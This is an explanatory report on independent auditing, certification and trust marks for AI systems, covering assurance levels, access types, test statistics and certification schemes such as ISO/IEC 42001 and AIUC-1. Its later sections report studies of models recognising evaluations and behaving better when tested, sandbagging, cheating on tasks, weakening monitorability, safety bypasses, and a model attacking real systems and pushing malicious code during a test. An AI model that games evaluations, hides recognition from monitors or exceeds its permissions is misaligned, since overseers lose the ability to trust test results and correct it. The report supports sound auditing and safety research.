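# Independent Audits, Licences and Trust Marks for AI Systems, and Who Pays for and Oversees the Auditors

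## What do auditors, certifiers and accreditors do, and what does a trust mark claim?

In third-party assurance of AI, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, and reports whether it meets stated requirements. The result may be an audit opinion, a certificate, a licence or a mark on the product. Outside bodies also examine company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny than these do.

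Independent checks are needed because people who buy, use or regulate an AI system can see very little of it. A hospital considering a medical advice chatbot for its patients can try the chatbot for an afternoon, but it has to take the maker's word for what data the maker used for training, which safety tests the maker ran, and what the chatbot tells patients at other hospitals.

Economists call it an information asymmetry when a seller knows things that bear on the deal and the buyer does not. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems this creates for buyers: choosing a good supplier before the purchase (the selection problem) and checking afterwards that the supplier keeps to the agreement (the monitoring problem). The paper also sorts hidden qualities by how hard they are to uncover. Credence attributes show up only over many observations. For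 example, no single patient could tell whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to older women, but an organisation that ran a few thousand test conversations could. Potemkin attributes can never be seen from outside. Nobody can tell from the chatbot's answers whether its maker tested it properly before release, so someone has to check inside the company.

It would help if developers published more, but Brundage and colleagues argue that this can't be enough for frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Developers have good reasons to keep many of the details confidential (a full account of a safeguard helps people get round it), and understanding those details takes expertise that most buyers lack. Outsiders who get a closer look usually do so under one-off contracts, and developers can substantially influence when the assessment happens,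 what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

Careful developers can also be at a disadvantage in the market, because care costs money and a careless developer can make the same promises for less. If buyers can't tell the two apart, care brings no commercial benefit. Certification is meant to fix this by giving developers credit for meeting a standard and putting them at risk of exposure if they fall short. The evidence that Cihon and colleagues cite comes from older fields. Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management certificate, found that certified firms were more likely to have real environmental practices in place, and that firms with those practices had improved environmental performance. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect cleaner firms being more likely to apply.

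### First, second and third parties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the usual vocabulary for this work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a first-party check as one that the maker performs on its own product. The check is still first-party if the maker hires a consultant to do it and controls the consultant's work. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that tries a chatbot before buying it. Regulators that protect consumers also count as second parties. A third-party check comes from someone who neither provides the product nor has a user's interest in it.

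The definition of a third party does not mention payment, and ISO/IEC warn that the term has nothing to do with who is a party to which contract, so a certifier paid entirely by the maker can still be a third party. The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier could easily be independent without being impartial.

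### Audits, certificates, marks and licences

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, which the examiner must know before starting, and it ends in a reported finding. Brundage and colleagues distinguish auditing from two narrower activities that are often part of it. Evaluation is any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation that runs it, such as scoring a chatbot on a thousand medical questions. Verification is confirming one particular claim, such as that the score in the maker's brochure matches the one in its test logs. Assurance is the justified confidence that these activities produce, and the term also covers the work of producing it.

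People in AI use "audit" and related words loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of integrated AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and that more than half did not specify the auditor's role. It concluded that most of these "audits" look more like evaluations. Over 66% of them were concepts or proposals, so the finding is mainly about research and may be unfair to commercial practice. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an assessment of the technology alone and "assurance" for one that also covers the process of building it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Because usage varies, a claim that an AI system has passed an audit is hard to interpret without knowing the criteria.

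Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration, but many writers, including Cihon and colleagues, call it "self-certification". Each certificate has a scope, which is the range of things it covers. The certifier can repeat its checks to keep the certificate valid (surveillance). It can also suspend the certificate temporarily or withdraw it permanently. A certificate alone does not give the buyer a legal guarantee.

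A trust mark is a public label showing that its holder has a certificate or has met a scheme's terms. At best, it means that some body found that a specific object met specific requirements on a specific date, which is probably less than most shoppers assume. Sometimes no outside body was involved. Cihon and colleagues describe the European Union's CE mark as resting on the maker's own declaration for low-risk products. They name two ways a mark can mislead. In symbol-substance decoupling, the holder does not meet the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, the holder meets every criterion, but the criteria don't achieve what the scheme's designers wanted.

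A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Debates about AI involve two kinds of licence that are easily confused, one for developers and one for auditors. A government could bar companies from releasing a medical chatbot without permission, in which case officials decide about the product itself. Or it could let only approved firms examine medical chatbots and report on them, in which case officials decide who is fit to judge the products and private auditors do the judging. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from a group of academics, companies and non-profits, suggests that governments license or approve private assurance providers that serve public objectives. American bills and laws call an AI auditor with that sort of government licence or designation an independent verification organisation (IVO).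 NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that if the credentials for auditors are too strict, there may be too few auditors to do the work.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. The accreditor does not assess the AI systems that the certifier or laboratory evaluates.

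### What a certificate can cover

The same maker could hold four quite different certificates, and each would tell the hospital something different.

| Object of the certificate | What it would mean for the chatbot | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A product | One version of the chatbot met the requirements when a laboratory tested it | Later versions, and the maker's other products |
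| Management procedures | The maker has set ways of reviewing risks, recording changes and handling complaints | Whether the chatbot's advice is any good |
| A whole organisation | The maker's systems, security and decision-making meet the criteria taken together | How one particular product behaves, unless the auditor looked at it closely |
| A person | An engineer or auditor has shown certain knowledge or experience | Whether the employer makes use of it |

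The Certification Working Group reports that people often think a certificate covers a product when it covers the company's management procedures. This confusion matters for AI because a company can follow an excellent procedure for reviewing risks and still ship a chatbot that gets drug doses wrong. The group wants joint certificates that cover both the procedures and the product.

The argument for examining the whole organisation is that a company rarely has just one system. It has older versions, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. If an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved of these, readers may take the finding, even an accurate one, as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. Certificates for people look like the weakest of the four types. Cihon and colleagues,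 using their own judgement, rated them low both for accuracy and for advancing the scheme's goals, because knowledge of AI methods goes out of date quickly and passing a course doesn't show that somebody will act well.

### One chatbot, from the standard to the state

Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot wants a product certificate. (The chatbot, the standard and the numbers here are invented.)

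First, a committee of doctors, engineers and company representatives writes a standard. One requirement is that the chatbot send test patients who describe the signs of a heart attack to emergency care in at least 98 of every 100 conversations. The committee could choose a bad requirement. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department, even for a sprained ankle, would pass this one. The certificate would then mislead even if everyone later in the chain did their work perfectly. Emergency doctors or researchers might notice after some months, but no one later in the chain is responsible for checking whether the standard makes sense. The Certification Working Group argues that governments have to settle what AI certification is for, because standards committees are the wrong place to decide what society wants.

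Next, a laboratory runs the test conversations and records the results. It may test a different version from the one patients use. Even with the same underlying model, a new filter, a changed hidden instruction or a different medical database can alter the answers. The test itself may also be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. A second laboratory repeating the work could catch such errors, and so could a certifier who compared version records, if anyone paid for the time.

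The certifier then reviews the laboratory's results, perhaps audits the maker's records as well, and decides whether to certify the chatbot. A wrongful certification is harder to spot than a wrongful refusal. The maker learns of a refusal the same day and will protest if the chatbot deserved to pass, but it has no reason to complain about a certificate it shouldn't have received. The hospital can't tell that the chatbot should have failed, which is why it wanted a certificate in the first place. The first person to notice may be a patient who comes to harm. Even then, one terrible answer wouldn't prove the certificate wrong, because the standard tolerates two failures in a hundred. Someone would have to be in a position to collect evidence from many patients and show a pattern of failures.

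An accreditor checks whether a certifier's staff are competent and impartial, and whether they treat like cases alike. It could fail by reading the certifier's manuals without closely examining its decisions. The public authority that authorises the accreditor might notice such a failure, and so might other accreditors, because accreditors can join groups whose members assess one another.

That authority is the last link in the chain. NIST's *Conformity assessment*, a page from the US government's standards institute, lists recognition of an accreditation programme's capability as a separate step after accreditation. A government can fail at this step by recognising an accreditor and then not checking on it, and legislators, courts and journalists are the people likely to notice, mostly after something has gone wrong. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditor can also draw its authority from contracts,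 from the owner of a certification scheme or merely from acceptance in the market, so there may be no government at the end of the chain.

Oversight of certifiers is still limited in AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditor. UKAS has since been working on accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management procedures.

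The worth of any AI certificate depends on who pays for the check and who oversees the checkers. Usually the maker chooses and pays both the laboratory and the certifier, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Some of the people who advised NTIA warned that an auditor can satisfy every formal rule on independence and still be captured by the client. Wrong certificates tend to go unnoticed, so an overseer has to look for them and have the power to impose penalties. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies.

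### Limited and reasonable assurance

Even honest, well-supervised examiners can differ in how much work they do. Accountants have terms for these levels of work, which writers on AI auditing have borrowed. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) gives the text of ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts. The standard distinguishes two levels of assurance by engagement risk, the risk that the examiner reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the examiner must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the examiner may stop sooner and leave more risk, as long as the work is likely to raise readers' confidence by a clearly more than trivial amount.

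The wording of a report's conclusion shows whether the examiner gave reasonable or limited assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), includes model wording for both. For reasonable assurance, the examiner gives a positive opinion that the company's claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the examiner reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the claim is materially misstated.

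Suppose the chatbot's maker claims that it met the 98-in-100 requirement all year. For limited assurance, an examiner might interview the staff responsible, compare the monthly figures with last year's and recheck a few dozen conversations. For reasonable assurance, the same examiner might rerun a much larger sample and confirm that the tested version was the version in use. "Limited" covers a wide range of effort, and an examiner who looked at very little could truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. ICAEW therefore advises examiners to describe their work in plain English. Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk that the examiner's conclusion is wrong.

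Limited assurance probably provides less confidence in claims about AI than in financial accounts. When an accountant reviews a company's half-year results, limited checks are defensible because the same accountant audited the full-year accounts and knows the books, and double-entry bookkeeping provides cross-checks. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet, where comparing trends may reveal very little. Chatbot test results seem closer to the carbon footprint than to the company's accounts.

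Neither limited nor reasonable assurance means that the examiner would catch a company that set out to deceive. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and the auditor's narrower mandate. Brundage and colleagues put limited and reasonable assurance at the bottom two of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They say audits at those levels may find honest mistakes but are less likely to find intentional deception. They reserve the detection of deception for the upper two levels, which in January 2026 they considered not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

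## How can an outside auditor establish what an AI system does?

What an auditor can find out about an AI system depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see. Anyone can question a finished chatbot, but an auditor needs the company's consent, or a law that compels the company to cooperate, to look inside the model, read the company's records or talk to its engineers. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty types of access a company could grant, from the model's weights to casual conversations with employees. Every type has blind spots, so a serious audit has to combine several.

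### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest way for an auditor to gather evidence is to use the product. An auditor sends the medical chatbot thousands of questions through its API (the interface that lets one program query another) and scores the answers. Auditors call this black-box access, because they see what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between. It shows how one version of the chatbot answers a particular set of questions. Auditors learn more if the company also supplies a version without safety filters, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed knowledge of them, which someone could extract by getting round the refusals. Black-box tests can miss abilities that only expert prompting or extra training would bring out, as well as failures too rare to appear in the sample. They also provide no evidence about systems that the company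 withheld from the auditor.

White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and its activations, the internal signals that arise as the model works on an answer. Grey-box access gives a partial view of these. With white-box access, an auditor can test whether a little more training would give the model a dangerous ability, and can look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But researchers can interpret only some of the activations, and a signal that marks deception in one set of conversations may mean something else in another. Companies are also reluctant to share weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.

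Company records can reveal things that testing the finished product would not. Test logs show whether the company ran a test ten times and published the best score. Incident reports describe failures that affected real patients in circumstances no tester imagined. But records contain only what somebody wrote down, and the company chooses which ones to hand over. An auditor can check for gaps through compute accounting, adding up the computing power used by every declared project and comparing the total with what the company's hardware could have delivered. A large discrepancy may point to an undeclared training run. Compute accounting is hard to do well, and Brundage and colleagues expect that less thorough audits will have to take claims about computing power on trust.

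Interviews help an auditor learn how the company makes decisions in practice. Its rules might require the safety team to approve every release, while the engineers know that the team has never held one back. Staff can also explain who wrote a document and under what pressure, which helps the auditor judge how far to trust it. But they can misremember, and some will worry about their jobs. Interviews seem more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing what the chatbot does.

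In a security inspection, the auditor checks whether an outsider could steal the model or tamper with it. A company may protect the service that customers use much better than the servers where it trains and stores its models. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. Because a stolen model runs without the company's filters, poor security can undo every other safeguard that the auditor approved. Auditors find the weaknesses they know to look for, but they could easily miss an employee who carries the model's weights out on a USB stick. A security inspection also doesn't check whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound.

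Monitoring after release covers real users at full scale. Auditors can sample conversations, or have software do it, and follow up when the answers change. For AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, developers commonly have a second AI model review the agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked how well this works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. Even in good conditions a monitor misses some cases, so when UK AISI used one to count how often models cheated in its tests, it treated the counts as lower bounds. Monitoring also usually catches a bad answer only after the patient has read it.

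### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AALs that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 combine these kinds of evidence in increasing depth. Each level includes the access auditors have at the level below it.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What readers must take on trust | Expected readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | Already possible |
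| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident history; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; safety-related internal messages; the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
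| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels support different conclusions. After three weeks of queries, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could make a statement about the whole company, such as that it had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that a well-funded company will try hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it could be used, for example, to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

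They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could mean, for example, those that have produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the best at the time. They leave open who should undergo AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits. Their minimum is modest, because an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and they concede that such work wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. Its main advantage is that auditors can do it now. The estimated costs, which they call very uncertain, would be trivial for a frontier developer but could put a small company with one medical chatbot out of business.

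The expected dates for the upper two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. One obstacle is that the auditor has to be confident the company has left out nothing important, and a change with serious consequences, such as switching off a safety filter, may leave hardly any trace. Rewards for whistleblowers would help. So would "proof of training", a group of techniques for confirming how a company used its computing power, but these techniques need more research before auditors can apply them to frontier models.

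Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. Arms inspectors face the same problem. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, could in principle solve this problem, but in January 2026 they still took too much computation for practical use at scale. AISI and the AI developer Anthropic had tried software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

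The upper levels also require constant monitoring, because a company can alter a system in seconds. The monitoring equipment would have to report such changes without leaking anything else. A low-tech alternative is to station auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions.

### How much a clean test can prove

Even with full access, an auditor can run only a limited number of tests. If the medical chatbot gives no dangerous answers in *n* test conversations, how high could its true failure rate still be?

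Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous answer in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the probability of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

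*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 10 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

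So 30,000 clean conversations support the claim that the chatbot gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 conversations. If patients used the chatbot 10 million times a day, that rate would still allow 1,000 dangerous answers every day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test isn't large enough to show it. One dangerous answer in the 30,000 conversations would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or from 1,000 dangerous answers a day to nearly 1,600. Laxer standards require far fewer test conversations. About 150 clean ones would be enough for the invented requirement that the chatbot handle 98 of every 100 heart-attack conversations correctly.

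The formula assumes that trials are independent, but test conversations often aren't. An auditor might produce 30,000 conversations by changing the names and ages in 300 scripts. If the chatbot's failures depend mainly on the script, those conversations are closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000, and the bound is about 1 in 100.

The test conversations also have to resemble real use. Suppose that 5% of patients' conversations are in a language the auditor did not test. At 10 million uses a day, that is 500,000 conversations a day that the test did not cover. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100 of them, that makes 5,000 dangerous answers a day, five times the ceiling the auditor calculated. More testing in the original languages would not reveal these failures.

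A failure rate is the wrong measure when users are hostile. Ordinary users run into a flaw by chance, but an attacker searches for it, uses it every time and may post it online. An input that would never turn up in a random sample can work on every attempt. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's first report on frontier AI trends, says that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. It also says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Time and skill are probably the right measures here, but several hours is only how long one team needed, and a cleverer or luckier attacker may need less.

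### Why a verdict goes out of date

A clean result applies to the system that the auditor tested, and companies update AI systems far more often than most regulated products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The most obvious cause is a new underlying model, but smaller changes can matter as much. The chatbot's maker could connect it to a tool for ordering prescriptions, so that it could order a wrong dose instead of only displaying one. The maker could also rewrite the hidden instructions to shorten answers and accidentally remove the warnings at the end of each one. Even if the software stays the same, the hospital could start using it to decide which patients to see first, a use that nobody tested.

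Strictly speaking, each of these changes resets *n* to zero. An auditor can carry over the old results only with a good argument that the change doesn't affect them. Such arguments are hard to make for AI systems, because components that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

A certification scheme can require new tests at fixed intervals or after certain events. Fixed intervals are easy to plan and enforce. They suit things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, which Brundage and colleagues propose examining in depth once or twice a year. But they leave long gaps between tests of software. If the maker updates its chatbot every week and the auditor tests it once a year, 51 of the year's 52 versions reach patients untested. The maker also knows when the auditor is coming and can prepare.

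Event-triggered audits take place when the risk changes, for instance after a new model, a new tool or a serious incident. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but there is no consensus on how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification. A low threshold would require almost constant re-testing, while a high one could let the maker change the chatbot completely through steps too small to count. The maker is usually the first to know about a change and has a reason to call it minor. Some changes involve no event, such as a gradual shift in what patients ask about.

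Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic reviews and event triggers with automated monitoring of the things that change fastest. They also propose live certification, in which the certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings. A material change in any of them would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Auditors may be able to detect that the maker has swapped the model by comparing statistical patterns in the product's answers with those of the version they tested. Researchers have done little work on whether this would also reveal new hidden instructions or filters, so the auditor would still need the maker's records for those. A fixed expiry date looks like a sensible backstop, because it catches changes that no trigger picked up.

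### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic of clean tests also holds only if a model behaves the same way under test as in use. That has become harder to defend because recent models can often tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) stresses that the term need not imply awareness in any philosophically loaded sense. For an auditor, it matters only whether the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

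Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked each of 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the weakest models ranked the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

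Those models were asked directly, but models also raise the possibility of being under evaluation unprompted. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or acting any differently.

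Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's recognition that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

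A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed nearly every case in which it recognised a test.

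The evidence on how recognition affects behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the difference between the two models is large.

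Other studies found small effects, or effects in the opposite direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues of models whose weights anyone can download. Adding remarks about being tested to the models' written reasoning, or deleting them, had at most small effects on their answers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the test did. The true purpose and a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

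A test result can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and an auditor has no standard correction to apply. For a certificate, the danger is a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Suppose the medical chatbot recognises 80% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises. Then only about 6,000 of the 30,000 clean conversations are evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, or from 1,000 dangerous answers a day to 5,000. If the chatbot recognised every test, even a billion clean conversations would put no upper bound on its failure rate with patients.

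Specialists with good access can still disagree about why a model behaves well in a test. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than the unusually aggressive Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised the test. A certifier with only the test scores would be less able to decide.

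### What auditors can do about it

The most direct remedy is to make tests more like real use, for example by building them from real conversations. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its agents' behaviour in safety tests and in real tasks, which at least shows how far a test can mislead. But newer models are better at spotting differences between tests and real use, so a test that is realistic enough this year may not be next year. Realism can also be dangerous. UK AISI gave agents internet access in a test of hacking ability, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests in real time. Precautions like these may well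 make it easier for models to recognise that they are being tested.

That incident also gave auditors a reason not to excuse bad behaviour in artificial settings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For auditors, a failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass on a test that the model recognised.

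With white-box access, auditors can check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements that found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a widely used coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. An auditor could use these readings to discard the least convincing tests. Researchers can also suppress the internal signal and see whether behaviour gets worse, but the size and even the direction of the change vary between models, and the altered model is no longer quite the product that patients use. An auditor with only black-box access can do none of this. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test, which may make them especially hard to audit with black-box access alone.

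A simpler check is to run the same test with and without telling the model that it is a test, as peralice did. This needs only black-box access, and a large difference in results is a clear warning that the model behaves differently when told it is being tested. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have recognised the unannounced version as a test too.

Auditors can also put less weight on the model's behaviour and more on the controls around it. If the chatbot cannot order a drug until a pharmacist approves the order, an auditor can inspect that control and try to bypass it. The result doesn't depend on whether the chatbot recognised a test. But pharmacists' time is expensive, and the control doesn't protect a patient at home who follows bad advice.

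Finally, the auditor can make a narrower claim. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which adds checks for test recognition to existing tests and produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For the medical chatbot, the claim might be that one version met the standard in English-language tests, although it probably recognised many of them as tests. That would be more honest than reporting only a pass, but a hospital would still have to decide whether to let patients use the chatbot.

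## What do today's AI certificates and trust marks attest?

The AI certificates and marks on sale in December 2026 differ most in whether anyone tests an AI system before awarding them. Some certifiers look only at how a company manages its AI work, while others test a product, usually one the company chose. Much of the public information comes from organisations that sell or hold the certificates, so it is good evidence of what a scheme includes but weak evidence of whether the scheme works.

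### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for management

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines by which a company runs its AI work. The company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard sets no maximum error rate. The company chooses its own targets, and the certifier checks that it has proper procedures for choosing and pursuing them.

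The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Outside oversight of the certifiers is better established here than for the newer AI marks. BSI, a British standards and certification company, lists accreditations for this work from the American, Dutch and British national accreditors in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. ISO (2025) has also published requirements for the certifiers themselves, ISO/IEC 42006.

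Suppose, using invented numbers, that the maker of the medical chatbot holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company lists wrong drug doses for children as a risk and has put a doctor in charge of it. Every month the doctor reviews 200 of the chatbot's dosing answers, and the company's own rules require action if more than 5% are wrong. In March the doctor finds 8 wrong answers, or 4%, records the result and reports it to management, which notes that the figure is within the limit. The certifier's auditor later selects the March file and finds that the review took place on time and the right people signed it. The certificate stays valid, although at that error rate about 2,000 answers a month are wrong if parents ask 50,000 dosing questions.

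Nobody in this example broke a rule. A careful auditor might ask why the company tolerates so many errors, since the standard requires it to consider harm to people. But if the company can show that it considered the harm and approved the limit, the auditor may have little ground for refusing a certificate. The certificate is still of some use to the hospital, because it means somebody counts the errors and keeps a file. The hospital could ask to see the file, and would learn far more from the 4% figure than from the certificate.

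### AIUC-1: a certificate for an agent

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, and certification includes attacking the agent to see what it does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote the standard, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to sell insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

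Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company first chooses which agents to put forward. AIUC then gathers policies and technical documents, identifies gaps and helps the company fix them. Next, AIUC tests the agent for made-up answers, data leaks, harmful output, unsafe use of tools and susceptibility to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman (2026) says in its partnership announcement that it collects audit evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. BSI likewise audits only the operational controls.

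AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives an example of a control paired with a test. The risk is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund. The company shows how it has restricted the agent's tools and capped refund amounts, and keeps a record of every tool call. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority. The report records the pass criteria, the tester's findings, any repairs and the result of the retest. Such a report is much closer to evidence about the agent's behaviour than an auditor's finding that the company has a refund policy.

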